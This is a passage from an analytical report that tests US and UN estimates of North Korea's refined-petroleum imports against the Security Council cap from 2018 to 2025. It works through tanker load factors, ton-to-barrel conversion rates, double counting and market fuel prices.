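China and Russia would have had to enforce a halt, primarily China, which AFP described as the source of most of North Korea's energy. Both governments wanted to reward North Korea for negotiating, and an order to cut off its lawful fuel would have punished it instead. In August, Russia's foreign ministry complained that Washington was trying to keep Pyongyang "under maximum pressure as long as possible" (quoted in Katzeff Silberstein, 2018). The United States had also just sanctioned Russian shipping companies over alleged transfers to North Korean vessels, so Russia had a direct interest in disputing the evidence about such transfers.

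The Americans also had an interest in the outcome. They wanted maximum pressure on North Korea during the talks, and a finding of breach would have provided it without losing them any fuel sales, since they sold North Korea none. These motives don't settle whether the estimate was right, because the suppliers' objections could still be valid and the American tanker count could still be accurate.

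Russia's and China's interests may nevertheless explain why better evidence would not have changed the outcome. In March and again in October, both countries agreed to sanction individual ships. This may be because a photograph of one ship is easier to accept than a calculation about a whole fleet, or because sanctioning a foreign smuggler's tanker did them no harm, while accepting the total would have stopped their own sales. The case of the Patriot helps to separate these explanations, because the ship was Russian and the evidence against it was relatively good, with film of the transfer and a change in draught that indicated it had discharged cargo. According to Haley, Russia consistently blocked sanctions on the ship.

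## How wrong could the estimate have been?

The American figure for January to May 2018 could easily have been too low by several hundred thousand barrels. It could also have been slightly too high, which matters for the American claim that North Korea had passed the cap even if every tanker was only one third full. In that case the total exceeded the cap by just 6,529 barrels, or 1.3 per cent, which is less than several of the possible errors.

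### How full were the ships?

The load factor has by far the largest effect on the estimate. Raising it from one third to 90 per cent multiplies the total by 2.7, while the choice of conversion factor changes the total by about a sixth at most. At 7.7 barrels per ton, the 89 port calls would deliver 500,000 barrels, the amount of the cap, if the average load were 32.9 per cent. The low case assumes 33.3 per cent, less than half a percentage point more, so it only just exceeds the cap.

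Differences between ships would largely cancel out over 89 calls. If a typical load was 20 percentage points above or below the fleet's average, chance alone would move the average by only about two points. If the true average was 50 per cent, a few nearly empty ships could not have kept the total under the cap. Loads would have had to be lower across the whole fleet, for example because the ships supplying the fuel were regularly short of it.

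Most of the evidence suggests that one third is too low. The Paek Ma's measured cargo filled about two thirds of its tonnage, and crews seem to have tried to fill their tanks. On 3 December 2019 the North Korean tanker Saebyol took fuel from two small vessels, which the Panel read as a sign that tankers meet several suppliers "to ensure fuller loads". In March 2019 a government had photographed the same ship beside one supplier that looked empty while another, heavily loaded, approached with its hoses ready. Each meeting adds to the risk of being photographed, so a captain content to go home one third full would probably have skipped the second one.

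One recorded cargo suggests that some deliveries may have been smaller than the low case assumes. The Viet Tin 01, a Vietnamese tanker, unloaded at Nampo in late February 2019. Singapore, its last recorded port of call, reported a cargo of 5,108 barrels to the Panel, according to the UN Panel of Experts (2019). The low case, which assumes tankers were one third full, averages 5,691 barrels per port call in the 2018 table. But the ship could have taken on more fuel after Singapore, because it waited off Kaohsiung in Taiwan for three days and had its AIS switched off for most of the month before it reached Nampo.

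### How many barrels are in a ton?

Tons measure weight and barrels measure volume, so the number of barrels in a ton depends on the fuel's density. Resolution 2397 gives a ratio only for crude oil. Its paragraph 4 limits crude to 4 million barrels or 525,000 tons, or about 7.619 barrels per ton.

The Panel's March 2020 report, issued by the UN Security Council, lists several other reasonable factors. The table below applies them to the 89 port calls and adds a row for diesel, based on a typical density of 0.84 kilograms per litre. The last column adds the roughly 14,000 tons that Russia and China had declared by July, assuming that none of it came in the tankers the analysts counted.

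| Barrels per ton | Basis | Barrels if one third full | Barrels if half full | One third full, plus declared fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 | Residual fuel oil | 421,000 | 631,500 | 510,600 |
| 7.5 | Diesel (approximate) | 493,400 | 740,100 | 598,400 |
| 7.619 | Crude oil ratio in the resolution | 501,200 | 751,800 | 607,900 |
| 7.7 | American estimate | 506,500 | 759,800 | 614,300 |
| 8.0 | Industry average for a basket of products | 526,300 | 789,400 | 638,300 |
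| 8.4 | Gasoline | 552,600 | 828,900 | 670,200 |

In the half-full column, every figure is well over the cap. In the one-third column, the result depends on the fuel, because the total drops below 500,000 barrels if the conversion factor is below 7.60. If an analyst rounds the load factor to 0.33, as the United States did in September, and also uses the resolution's crude oil ratio, the low case falls to about 496,200 barrels, which is below the cap, though either change alone leaves it just above.

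The fuel oil row is the least likely. Von Hippel and Hayes (2020), in *Updated Estimates of Refined Product Supply and Demand in the DPRK*, a Nautilus Institute study, point out that North Korea can burn coal instead of heavy fuel oil for most purposes. Its main refinery also added a unit in about 2016 that turns heavy oil into gasoline and diesel, which are more useful, so the country has little reason to smuggle in fuel oil.

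Diesel is much more likely. Von Hippel and Hayes assume that unreported Russian shipments in the years before the cap were 90 per cent diesel and 10 per cent gasoline. That mixture has about 7.59 barrels per ton, which gives a low case of 499,300 barrels, 700 under the cap. Nobody has published the actual mixture for 2018, so the American factor of 7.7 is defensible, but it may be slightly too high.

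Go's study for the Asan Institute seems to have used a lower factor. It converted the Paek Ma's cargo of about 10,700 barrels to 1,504 tons, which implies 7.1 barrels per ton. Its 2018 estimate of 7,410 barrels a day at a 70 per cent load comes to about 2.7 million barrels for the year. Scaling the US Treasury's full-load total down to 70 per cent gives about 2.9 million. The two totals differ in about the same proportion as the conversion factors, so the conversion probably explains most of the gap. If so, the choice of factor, which neither Go nor the Treasury explained, changed the annual total by more than 200,000 barrels, or almost half the cap.

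### The Committee could not agree on a conversion rate

China and Russia report their deliveries in tons, but the Committee had no rate for converting tons to barrels, so it could not compare even the declared fuel with the cap. The Panel asked for a single rate in its report on 2018 and again in March 2020. It also wanted the Committee to specify which ton it meant, since metric, American and British tons differ, and to publish each delivery in barrels as soon as a supplier reported it.

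As an illustration, the Panel applied the crude oil ratio to the 53,626 tons that China and Russia had so far declared for 2019, and got 408,576 barrels. It warned that the true number could be higher or lower because nobody had recorded the density of the fuel. A footnote records that "a couple of experts" on the Panel disagreed with the basis for the rates and calculations, but it does not name them or give their reasons.

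Talmon and Dickmann-Peña (2020), in *Germany accuses Russia and China of obstructing the implementation of Security Council resolutions*, tested the declared totals of 41,459 tons for 2018 and 56,207 tons for 2019, and both stay under the 500,000-barrel cap at every conversion rate from 6.4 to 8.4 barrels per ton. But the rate did determine whether the Secretary had to warn governments. At the fuel oil rate, the 2019 total is about 359,700 barrels, which is below the first warning level of 375,000. At the crude oil rate it is 428,200, which would have required the first notice. At the gasoline rate it is 472,100, which would have required the second notice as well and was within 3,000 barrels of the level at which all sales must stop.

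Germany's ambassador, Christoph Heusgen, chaired the Committee in 2019 and 2020 and could not settle the question. In July 2020 Russia and China wrote to the Committee that any attempt to turn their tons into barrels was "ill-founded" while no conversion rate existed. Heusgen raised the matter in the Security Council in November and then told reporters that the two countries were "politicising this topic". A spokesperson for China's mission replied that the resolution did not specify a unit of measurement and that the talks involved "complicated technical issues".

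China had a point about the unit, because the text that the UN Security Council adopted states the cap in barrels but asks suppliers to report only "the amount" of each sale. The supposed technical difficulty of converting between units is harder to believe. Talmon and Dickmann-Peña note that the industry has standard conversions, that Chinese and Russian energy companies use them, and that neither government ever proposed a rate. They conclude that the two governments were using the issue to prevent a notice that would have stopped exports. This is an inference about motive, but a fair one after three years of talks without a proposal from either government.

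### Port calls that brought in no foreign fuel

The total is too high if it counts any port call that brought in nothing from abroad. In the low case, removing two average calls would put the total under the cap. At half load it would take removing 31, about a third of all the calls in the table, and at 90 per cent load it would take removing 57.

Two mistakes in 89 is not many, and tankers do enter North Korean ports for other reasons. The Sen Lin 01, which delivered fuel to Nampo repeatedly in 2019, was also in dry dock there for a time. An analyst who counted that visit as a delivery would have overcounted deliveries by one.

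Von Hippel and Hayes suggest that some of the tankers could also have been carrying fuel from North Korea's own refinery at Sinuiju, on the Chinese border, which runs on crude oil that China sends by pipeline. They assume that the pipeline carried 715,000 tons in 2018. The low case exceeds the cap by only about 850 tons, so if a tiny share of the refinery's output was shipped along the coast and counted as imports, the low case would no longer exceed the cap. No published evidence shows such voyages, but the strongest American evidence, images of tankers moored at Nampo's offloading buoys, cannot rule them out, because a tanker carrying domestic diesel would use the same buoys.

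The same two analysts suggest that the United States may have counted some fuel twice when a ship carried it from one port to another. One candidate is the Sam Ma 2, which the July table lists at both Hamhung and Chongjin in April and again in May, and which also has a possible duplicate entry for April. If the ship brought one cargo a month and split it between the two ports, the method counted five cargoes instead of two. The three extra cargoes add about 13,300 barrels to the low case, twice the margin over the cap.

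The evidence for the 18 east coast calls is generally weaker, because the American images of unloading all come from Nampo. Without those calls, the low case falls to about 414,000 barrels, which is below the cap, while the half-full case is still above it at about 621,000. Leaving out all 18 is surely too strict, since these ships were tankers and some were already under sanctions for smuggling fuel. But the low case exceeds the cap only if most of those calls were real deliveries.

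### Was declared fuel counted twice?

The 2018 table left out declared deliveries, which would make its total too low unless some of the declared fuel arrived in tankers the analysts had already counted.

Some of the fuel in the American count may also be in the Committee's figures. The US Treasury sanctioned Profinet, a Russian port agent, for serving North Korean ships in Russian ports on at least six occasions. Two of those ships, the Chon Myong 1 and the Rye Song Gang 1, are in the July table, with four port calls between them. The Treasury said they had carried thousands of tons of refined oil products. If they loaded fuel in Russia and Moscow declared it, that fuel would be counted twice. At one third full, the four calls come to about 30,000 barrels. But the ships may have called at Russian ports only to fill their own fuel tanks.

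The Panel admitted in 2024 that it could not tell declared tanker deliveries from undeclared ones. That leaves a range instead of a single total. If S is the fuel in the tankers that analysts sighted, D is the declared fuel and O is the part that belongs to both, then:

total = S + D − O

The overlap, O, must be between zero and D. If every declared barrel came in a sighted tanker, O equals D and the total is S. If none did, the total is S + D. In the low case, the total is therefore between 506,500 and about 614,300 barrels, plus any deliveries that were neither sighted nor declared.

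The true figure is probably nearer the upper end of that range. Von Hippel and Hayes report that Russia's declared products travel by ship, rail and truck, and that some of China's doubtless cross the land border. Fuel delivered by land cannot have been counted in the tanker sightings. The United States made the same assumption of little or no overlap, to its own advantage, in June 2019, when it said that its one-third scenario for that year passed the cap once declared deliveries were added. That is correct only if few or none of those deliveries were already in its count.

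Counting declared fuel changes the conclusion for the low case. The unfavourable version, which uses 0.33 for the load and the crude oil ratio, gives 496,200 barrels. The total would exceed the cap if only about 500 of the 14,000 declared tons, less than 4 per cent, arrived by some means other than the sighted tankers.

The 14,000 tons are slightly uncertain because the total that Russia and China had reported by 12 July may include some June deliveries. The Korea Times' *China supplies 1,536 tons of refined oil to N. Korea in May* (2019) gives China's deliveries for January to May 2018 as 5,920 tons, or about 45,600 barrels at the American conversion factor. If the sighted tankers carried none of that oil, adding it alone raises the low case to about 552,000 barrels.

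### Deliveries that the analysts missed

Missed deliveries can only make the estimate too low. The July table lists calls by "DPRK tankers", so it was not designed to include foreign tankers that sailed straight into port. In August 2019 the Panel described such voyages as a previously unreported method, so in early 2018 they were either rare or unnoticed. If they were unnoticed, the estimate could be much too low, because these ships tend to be bigger. For the first ten months of 2019 the United States counted 64 deliveries by foreign tankers, totaling at least 560,000 barrels if each ship was one third full. That is 8,750 barrels per delivery, about one and a half times the average call in the 2018 table.

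Cloud can also leave large gaps in satellite coverage. In November and December 2019, the Panel used commercial satellite images to count cargo ships at Nampo's coal terminal. It got usable images on only 27 of the 60 days. On those days it saw at least 16 cargo ships at the dock, and it concluded that the real number was higher.

The chance of missing a ship in such a gap depends on how long it stays. If 27 days in 60 are clear and the clear days fall at random, a ship in port for one day has a 45 per cent chance of being seen, and a ship that stays two days has a chance of about 70 per cent. The Viet Tin 01 arrived at Nampo on 26 February 2019 and left the next day, so tanker visits can be short. The real chance of seeing a two-day visit is lower than this calculation gives, because cloudy days come in runs and can hide the whole visit.

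These percentages do not apply directly to the American tanker count, because the United States had its own satellites and other sensors, and radar works through cloud. Nobody has published the share of arrivals that the count missed, so it cannot be corrected.

Gaps in the imagery can also produce false arrivals. If cloud hides a waiting tanker for a week, an analyst may think it left and came back. The small tanker Ji Song 6 appears three times at Nampo in March 2018. A ship that meets its suppliers in the East China Sea could make three round trips in a month, but without dates, outsiders can't tell whether the Ji Song 6 made three voyages or made two and had a long wait. The Panel said it took care not to double-count coal ships and counted only those with coal visible in the hold. The Americans couldn't make the second check because a tanker's cargo is hidden below deck.

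The count omits all fuel that came by land. Von Hippel and Hayes assumed that some smuggled products crossed the border by rail or truck, although for 2019 they thought it highly likely that ships carried most, perhaps nearly all, of the unreported fuel. The omission probably makes the estimate a little too low.

### Which of the 2018 claims hold up?

North Korea had probably passed the cap by the end of May, as the United States claimed in July. With tankers half full, the estimate exceeds the cap under every conversion factor in the table, even if 18 average port calls delivered nothing. With tankers one third full, it also exceeds the cap if a modest part of the declared fuel came by other routes. But the United States presented this low case as a minimum that passed the cap on the port calls alone, and two mistaken port calls or a cargo mix with slightly more diesel would bring it below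 the cap. The July table alone therefore could not show that North Korea must have passed the cap by 30 May.

By 18 August the same objections were much weaker. Von Hippel and Hayes give the totals for the 148 deliveries as about 108,000 tons at one third full, 164,000 at half and 295,000 at 90 per cent. The low figure is about 830,000 barrels at the American factor, which matches Haley's "over 800,000". It would fall below the cap only if about 60 of the 148 calls were mistakes. Even if every ship was one third full, every cargo was fuel oil and a quarter of the calls delivered nothing, the total would still be about 518,000 barrels. Declared fuel would raise it further. Park (2018), in *Russia supplied more oil to N. Korea than China*, put the declared total at 22,433 tons by mid-October.

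Von Hippel and Hayes knew most of these objections and had raised several themselves, but they still thought it improbable that all of the fuel had come through permitted sales. They assumed unreported imports of about 160,000 tons, or roughly 1.2 million barrels, for 2018. They based this partly on the American table, so it is not an independent check, but it shows how far two sceptical readers were willing to lower the numbers.

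The high figures are weaker. For the total to reach 1.37 million barrels by May, the tankers would have to be 90 per cent full on average, but the one North Korean tanker with a known cargo was about two thirds full. The high total for the 148 deliveries, 295,000 tons, is about four and a half times the cap, so the September paper's "almost six times" was an overstatement.

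## What did the estimates for later years show?

From 2019 to 2023 the United States kept counting tankers, and more and more governments signed the results it sent to the Committee. Every count put North Korea over the cap, but the Committee acted on none of them. The amounts varied widely. At the same load factor, the estimate for the first eight months of 2022 was about a fifth of the estimate for the first nine months of 2020.

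The published totals understate that fall, because by 2022 the governments had raised the load factor in their low case from one third to 60 per cent. The table below therefore applies the same three load factors to every count. Figures in italics are converted from the published ones. The declared amounts use the crude oil ratio of 7.619 barrels per ton.

| Period | Deliveries counted | Barrels if one third full | Barrels if 60 per cent full | Barrels if 90 per cent full | Declared barrels | States behind the estimate |
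|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, whole year | 263 | *1.40 million* | *2.52 million* | 3.78 million | 315,900 | 1 |
| 1 January to 23 April 2019 | 70 | *405,000* | *729,000* | 1.093 million | 176,500 (to April) | 26 |
| January to October 2019 | – | almost 1.5 million | *about 2.6 million* | almost 4 million | 428,200 (whole year) | 1 |
| 1 January to 30 May 2020 | 56 | – | – | – | – | 43 |
| January to September 2020 | 121 | over 1.5 million | *2.7 to 3.0 million* | over 4 million | 136,200 (whole year) | 1 |
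| January to August 2022 | 45 | *under 300,000* | *about 530,000* | nearly 800,000 | – | 52 |
| 1 January to 15 September 2023 | 87 | *563,000* | 1.02 million | 1.52 million | – | 55 |

### More signatures and bigger ships in 2019

On 11 June 2019 the United States sent the Committee its first count of the year, with the same request as in 2018. This time 25 other states also signed. According to the UN Panel of Experts, the paper listed 70 deliveries up to 23 April and estimated that the cap had been exceeded in all three scenarios.

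In the low case, imports exceeded the cap only if the declared deliveries were added. If the tankers brought 1.093 million barrels at 90 per cent full, they brought about 405,000 at one third full, which is 95,000 short of the cap. China and Russia had declared 23,169 tons by April, or about 178,000 barrels at the American conversion factor. For the total to exceed the cap, more than half of that declared fuel had to have arrived in something other than the tankers the analysts counted.

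That is possible, but Russia had declared about four fifths of the tonnage, and part of Russia's fuel leaves by sea. The low case was therefore weaker than it had been in July 2018, when 4 per cent would have been enough. The half-full case, at about 607,000 barrels, was above the cap on its own. North Korea had probably passed the cap by 23 April, but the claim that it had done so in every scenario depended on an assumption about overlap.

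Russia and China replied on 18 June. Russia said a decision was "premature" and that it was still considering the American information on the alleged transfers and "the results of the computer modelling", almost the same phrase it had used nine months earlier. China wanted "more evidence and information to make a judgment".

By the autumn, the low estimate exceeded the cap even without counting declared fuel. In November the United States reported that deliveries from January to October came to almost three times the 500,000-barrel cap if the tankers were one third full, more than four times if half full and almost eight times if fully laden (UN Panel of Experts, 2020). The total would have stayed under the cap only if the average tanker had carried no more than about 11 per cent of its deadweight tonnage. Russia and China again asked for more conclusive evidence.

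Much of the increase came from foreign tankers delivering directly to Nampo. Up to April, the Panel could name three of these tankers, which had made about a dozen visits, ten of them by the Sen Lin 01. The 64 deliveries that foreign tankers had made by the end of October accounted for nearly two fifths of the estimated total, or 1.531 million barrels if the ships were 90 per cent full. In some months after May, foreign tankers delivered more than North Korean ships did.

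Sanctions may have encouraged direct delivery, which is simpler than meeting small boats at sea. The New Regent had been supplying North Korean tankers offshore when the Committee sanctioned it in October 2018, taking away its flag and barring it from ports worldwide. A government told the Panel that this had probably led North Korea to use the ship for direct deliveries instead. That makes sense, because a tanker already barred from other ports has little to lose by docking at Nampo.

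The new ships ranged from 1,000 to 10,000 tons, so one mistaken sighting could change the total by much more than in 2018. At one third full, a 10,000-ton tanker counts for about 25,700 barrels, four times as much as the Sam Jong 2. But these ships were less likely to be only one third full, because a tanker that loads at a commercial terminal and sails directly to its customer has no obvious reason to leave most of its tanks empty.

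### Fewer deliveries but more fuel in 2020

North Korea closed its borders in early 2020 to keep out COVID-19, yet the estimates went up. In July, 43 states estimated in a report to the Committee that imports had already "far exceeded" the annual cap by 30 May (UN Panel of Experts, 2020). They had counted 56 shipments. By the end of September the count had reached 121, and suppliers had reported none of those deliveries to the Committee (UN Panel of Experts, 2021).

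The United States had counted 148 deliveries by mid-August 2018, so the number of trips had fallen, but the ships were larger. The Panel estimated that imports in 2020 were over three times the cap if the tankers were 33 per cent full, nearly five times at 50 per cent and over eight times at 90 per cent. These figures are consistent for a single fleet only if imports in the 90 per cent case were between about 8.2 and 9 times the cap, or 4.1 to 4.5 million barrels. That is at least 33,000 barrels per delivery, more than double the figure for early 2019. Several governments told the Panel that imports may have grown partly because North Korea had acquired larger ships.

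NK News' *North Korea may have exceeded its yearly fuel cap* reported that the country may have used up that year's whole allowance in January. Bringing in 500,000 barrels on ships of that year's average size would take about 15 deliveries if they were 90 per cent full, and about 40 if they were one third full. The analysts counted only 56 deliveries in five months, so the January date is plausible if the tankers were nearly full and very unlikely if they were one third full.

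Some of the objections to the 2018 table were weaker for the 2020 table, which gave the date of each arrival along with the ship's name, identification number, port, last known flag and tonnage. Outsiders could use the dates to check whether a tanker had had time to leave and return between two entries, which they could not do with the July 2018 table because it gave only months.

But the smugglers had also changed their methods, which created new chances for error. From late July 2020, North Korea had probably barred all foreign ships from entering Nampo as a precaution against COVID-19. Foreign tankers instead stopped outside the lock gate and pumped their cargo into North Korean tankers, which carried it into port. An analyst who logged both the foreign ship at the gate and the North Korean ship at the pier as deliveries would have counted one cargo twice. We don't know whether anyone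 made this mistake, but the dates in the table make it possible to look for such pairs.

Identity fraud could distort the tonnage as well, because analysts look it up under the ship's name. In 2020 a tanker called the New Konk, which had delivered to Nampo several times, began broadcasting the identity of another tanker, the Mouson 328. The Mouson 328 had already taken on a third identity, so no second ship was sending the same signal to reveal the fraud. The Panel's evidence for the swap included the ship's measurements in a satellite image. The New Konk is 112 metres long and 18.5 metres wide, while the Mouson 328 is 107.5 metres long and 16.5 metres wide. Because the ships were so similar in size, an analyst relying on the radio signal would have recorded the wrong tonnage, but probably not by a wide margin.

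The pickups at sea became harder to watch. The Panel reported that suspect tankers kept moving into Chinese territorial waters, where foreign patrol vessels cannot follow. When it asked China about some of these ships, China replied that it could not investigate on such limited information and could confirm only that they had not entered Chinese ports. The tankers' use of Chinese waters made it harder to trace each cargo from supplier to port, the kind of evidence Russia wanted, but it did not affect the port count because it did not hide arrivals in North Korea.

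A sighting of two ships together did not always mean a delivery. The New Regent, disguised as a ship called the Hang Yu 11, tried to buy fuel from a South Korean tanker, and the tanker's owner accepted the false papers. The Panel verified that no transfer took place.

China and Russia together declared 17,877 tons for 2020, less than a third of their total for 2019. Judging by the Committee's figures alone, North Korea's fuel imports had fallen sharply, but the American estimate for that year was the highest yet.

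In January 2021, the month after Germany's ambassador stopped chairing the Committee, its members settled one old dispute by agreeing on formulas for converting tons to barrels. The Committee could then compare declared deliveries with the cap without arguing over units. The agreement did not help with estimates of undeclared fuel, where the size of each load was uncertain.

### The low case moves from one third to 60 per cent

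The estimate for 2021 was about 525,000 barrels, 5 per cent over the cap. North Korea's borders were still largely closed, so the fall is not surprising. If two or three port calls were counted by mistake, the true total would be below the cap.

A group of 52 states, including every member of the G7 and every EU country except Sweden, told the Committee that there were 45 deliveries between January and August 2022. Global Trade Review's *North Korea scaling up vessel acquisition to dodge fuel import cap* (2023) put the amount at nearly 800,000 barrels and described a low case in which the tankers were loaded to 60 per cent. The 800,000 figure almost certainly assumes tankers loaded to 90 per cent, because it works out at about 17,800 barrels per delivery, close to the 17,500 in the 90 per cent case for 2023. At 60 per cent, the total for those eight months would be about 530,000 barrels.

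If the tankers had been one third full, the load factor the United States had defended in 2019, the same 45 deliveries would have brought in fewer than 300,000 barrels. Even if deliveries had continued at the same pace through December, the year's total would have been about 445,000. The 2022 count therefore showed a breach by August only if the tankers were at least 56 per cent full on average, or if enough declared fuel came by other routes. The conclusion depends more heavily on the change in the low case here than in any other count in the table.

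The evidence supports the change. The Paek Ma's cargo had already made one third look low. The UN Panel of Experts also reported that by 2022, foreign "direct delivery" tankers were transferring their cargo to North Korean tankers inside North Korea's exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. A North Korean tanker that meets a large tanker close to home can fill up in one stop, so the ships should have been fuller than in 2018, when some of the suppliers were small unmarked boats.

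The 60 per cent load assumed in the new low case is hard to reconcile with the justification for the old one-third figure. No obvious change by 2022 had raised the smallest cargo worth a voyage from one third to 60 per cent of capacity. The two figures make sense together only if one third was the smallest load a voyage might carry and 60 per cent is a cautious guess at the average. An average is a better basis for estimating a total, but it means the low case is no longer a lower bound. The change also makes the published series misleading at a glance. The low case fell from over three times the cap in 2020 to about twice the cap in 2023, but on the old basis it would have fallen to 1.1 times.

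The 2023 count was much stronger than the one for 2022. The 55 states that had signed by then counted 87 deliveries by 15 September, all by North Korean tankers. The deliveries totalled 1.02 million barrels if the tankers were 60 per cent full and 1.52 million if they were 90 per cent full. This time the conclusion would have held even at the old load factor, because the fleet would have passed the cap at an average load of about 30 per cent. China and Russia still disputed it, according to NK News' *North Korea breached oil import cap, smuggling up to 1.5M barrels* (2024).

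The word "smuggling" in that headline slightly overstates the evidence, because some of the 87 cargoes may have been lawful Chinese or Russian sales that the Panel could not tell apart from the rest. This affects how much of the total was illegal, but not whether North Korea exceeded the cap. The confusion about units also continued in 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* (2024), which summarized the same findings but gave the cap as 500,000 tons instead of 500,000 barrels. That would allow North Korea more than seven times as much fuel.

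The 55 governments that signed endorsed a shared count, and nothing suggests that most of them had counted tankers themselves. Their support made the objections of Russia and China look more isolated, but under the Committee's consensus rule those two objections were as effective as they had been when only one government had signed.

### Russia ends the Panel and stops reporting

On 28 March 2024, a few weeks after the Panel published the 2023 count, Russia vetoed the renewal of the Panel's mandate. By then the United States and South Korea were accusing North Korea of supplying weapons for Russia's war in Ukraine, which Russia and North Korea denied, according to Radio Free Asia's *US warns of Russia-North Korea refined petroleum trade*. Russia, a petroleum supplier that had disputed the tanker counts, had by the American account become a major buyer of North Korean weapons.

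Two days after the Panel closed at the end of April, a US official told Reuters that Russia had shipped more than 165,000 barrels of refined petroleum to North Korea in March alone from its Pacific port of Vostochny, and that Russian shipments had already pushed the year's imports over the cap (MarineLink, *Russia Shipping Oil to North Korea Above UN Mandated Levels*). John Kirby, the White House national security spokesman, gave the same number in public and added that Russian and North Korean ports were so close together that "Russia could sustain these shipments indefinitely" (Kyodo, via Nordot).

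The March figure alone is a third of the annual cap. For imports to have passed the cap by 2 May, another 335,000 barrels must have arrived in January, February and April, from Russia or elsewhere. That is plausible, at about 112,000 barrels a month, but Kirby's figure covers only March, so it can't confirm the remainder.

Counting tankers where they load has two advantages over counting them at Nampo. A tanker at an oil terminal is less likely to have come for repairs or shelter, and analysts can compare how low it sits in the water before and after loading. The Open Source Centre, a British non-profit research group, used a similar method in a study it shared with the BBC in November 2024. It used satellite images to identify 43 visits by more than a dozen North Korean tankers to one oil terminal since March. Pictures of the ships at sea appeared to show them arriving empty and leaving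 almost full. The group estimated that they had carried away more than a million barrels in eight months, twice the annual cap.

That comes to about 23,000 barrels per visit. At this rate, the American figure for March would take seven visits, and 43 visits in eight months averages between five and six a month. The two estimates are therefore consistent, but the Open Source Centre's is more useful because it includes the number of ships observed. Like every earlier count, it leaves out the visits that satellites missed.

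In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to replace the Panel. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between Russia and North Korea and put Russia's deliveries of refined petroleum at over a million barrels. This agrees with the Open Source Centre's figure, but it is only weak confirmation if both estimates rely on the same satellite pictures.

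The team can publish without Russia's or China's approval, so no member can hold up a report as Russia and the United States did in 2018. But its findings carry less weight with the governments that most need persuading, because it has no Russian or Chinese experts and no formal connection to the Committee. When Russian and Chinese experts signed the old Panel's reports, their governments could not easily dismiss the findings as Western.

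### Seven times the cap in 2025

The most recent estimate is from South Korea's National Intelligence Service, and Yu Yong-weon, an opposition member of parliament, disclosed it in June 2026. It put North Korea's 2025 imports of refined oil from China and Russia at more than 3.5 million barrels, over seven times the cap (The Korea Times' *N. Korea exports 1.5 mil. tons of coal in 2025 despite sanctions* (2026)). The agency described China as the main supply route.

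This figure deserves more caution than the earlier ones. A politician made it public to attack his government for imposing no new sanctions, and it came without a count of ships, a load factor or a conversion factor. If the agency assumed that every tanker was 90 per cent full, the same ships would have brought about 1.3 million barrels at one third full. That is still more than two and a half times the cap, so the agency's choice of load factor affects the size of the excess but not the conclusion that imports passed the cap.

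Seven times the cap looks high but possible in a rough check against the other numbers. If Russia had kept up its March 2024 pace throughout 2025, it would have shipped about 2 million barrels. Adding that year's declared deliveries brings the total to about 2.5 million, or five times the cap. The remaining million barrels would have had to come from larger Russian shipments, or from Chinese and other suppliers smuggling much more than they declared.

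The declared total for 2025 was 483,139 barrels, or 96.6 per cent of the cap, according to the Miami Herald's *South Korean lawmaker says North Korea evaded U.N. sanctions* (2026). Yu said that Russia had not reported any refined petroleum shipments to North Korea since early 2024. If so, the declared barrels are presumably almost all Chinese, and China declared nearly three times as much in 2025 as the roughly 173,000 barrels it reported for 2019. In that case, analysts can also add the sighted fuel from tankers loading at Vostochny to the declared total without double counting, which was a problem in the earlier estimates, because Russia declared none of that fuel.

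Under Russia's July 2018 interpretation, its own undeclared fuel would not count toward the cap. Even without that fuel, the declared total was about 8,000 barrels above the 95 per cent level, which should trigger the notice to stop selling. It is unclear whether the Secretary issued the notice. Suppliers have thirty days to report a sale, so the reports that took the total past that level may have arrived only in January 2026, too late to stop sales in 2025. A final total between 95 and 100 per cent is consistent with China obeying a notice, but also with China watching the limit and stopping on its own.

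## Do other kinds of evidence agree with the tanker counts?

Most of the totals so far depend on an assumed tanker load, so a government that distrusts the assumption has no reason to accept them. A useful check needs different evidence, such as a cargo with paperwork or the price of diesel in a North Korean market. These checks support the finding that much more fuel came in than China and Russia declared. They also cast doubt on the highest estimates, but do little to show which of the lower estimates is right.

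### Cargoes with paperwork

The largest documented cargo is the 57,623 barrels that the Yuk Tung loaded in October 2018. At 7.7 barrels per ton, it weighed about 7,500 tons, more than any ship in the July 2018 table could carry. Tankers like those would have needed about four trips to bring it to North Korea if they were 90 per cent full, or ten if they were one third full. Smugglers could evidently buy enough fuel at once to fill several North Korean tankers, which counts against the idea that ships went home mostly empty because suppliers were short of fuel.

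But the paperwork covers only the first handover. In its final report on 2018, the UN Panel wrote that nobody had provided credible documents to verify where the fuel ended up. The Panel also called the transfer "unprecedented", so this case is a poor guide to a typical load.

Records for the Viet Tin 01 suggest much smaller loads than the American method assumes. Manifold Times' *Alert* (2019), from a Singapore publication on ship fuel, lists the tanker at 5,453 deadweight tons. The 5,108 barrels that Singapore reported weigh about 663 tons, so the ship left port about 12 per cent full. The American method would have counted 14,000 barrels for its visit to Nampo if it assumed the ship was one-third full, 2.7 times what Singapore reported.

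The one-third assumption rules out sailing for more than three weeks with nearly empty tanks, because such a trip would be uneconomic. A second loading during the stop off Kaohsiung would explain the voyage, but nobody has published evidence of one.

If every tanker had been as empty as the Viet Tin 01 was when it left Singapore, the American count for January to October 2019 would still be just over the cap, but the count for January to May 2018 would fall to about 185,000 barrels, far below it.

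The only other measured load is the Paek Ma's, which Go put at about two thirds, or 62 per cent at the American conversion factor. Two ships, at 12 and 62 per cent, are too few to establish a fleet average. In November 2018 a government told the Panel that six North Korean tankers made half of all the transfers, and neither of these two ships was among the six. Weighing a few cargoes from those six would have improved the estimate more than recording another fifty port calls.

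### Fuel prices in North Korean markets

In an August 2019 report published by the UN Security Council, the Panel took "overall stable prices" for gasoline and diesel as a sign that North Korea was not short of fuel. The prices come from news outlets with contacts inside the country. Daily NK, a South Korean outlet, phones several traders and cross-checks their answers, and Asia Press, based in Osaka, relies on citizen journalists.

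The first two rows of the table below use Asia Press figures from DW's *Russia 'increasing oil exports' to North Korea*. The next three use a Reuters analysis of Daily NK's data, which the Times of Oman published as *North Korean fuel prices drop, suggesting UN sanctions being undermined*. The last row converts a price of 15,500 won from Daily NK's *Optimism rising as fuel prices dip in North Korea*, at about 8,000 won to the dollar. Italics mark figures calculated from the published ones.

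| Date | Gasoline (dollars per kilogram) | Diesel (dollars per kilogram) |
|---|---|---|
| Early November 2017 | *2.67* | *2.05* |
| Late 2017 | about 2.00 | 0.82 |
| 27 March 2018 | 2.22 | *1.02* |
| 5 June 2018 | 1.86 | – |
| 24 July 2018 | 1.24 | 0.85 |
| December 2018 | *1.94* | – |

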